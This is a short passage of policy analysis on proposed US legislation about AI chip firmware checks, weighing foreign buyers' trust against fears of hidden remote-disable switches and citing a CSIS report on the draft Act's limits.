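The warning about lost trust is harder to dismiss, because foreign buyers can't easily tell a firmware check from a hidden off switch. Lawmakers seem to have taken some account of this. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft of the Act it examined excluded consumer hardware and barred features that could disable a chip without due process. That limits what the US government may require, but foreign buyers would still have to take the chipmaker's word that the firmware contained nothing more.
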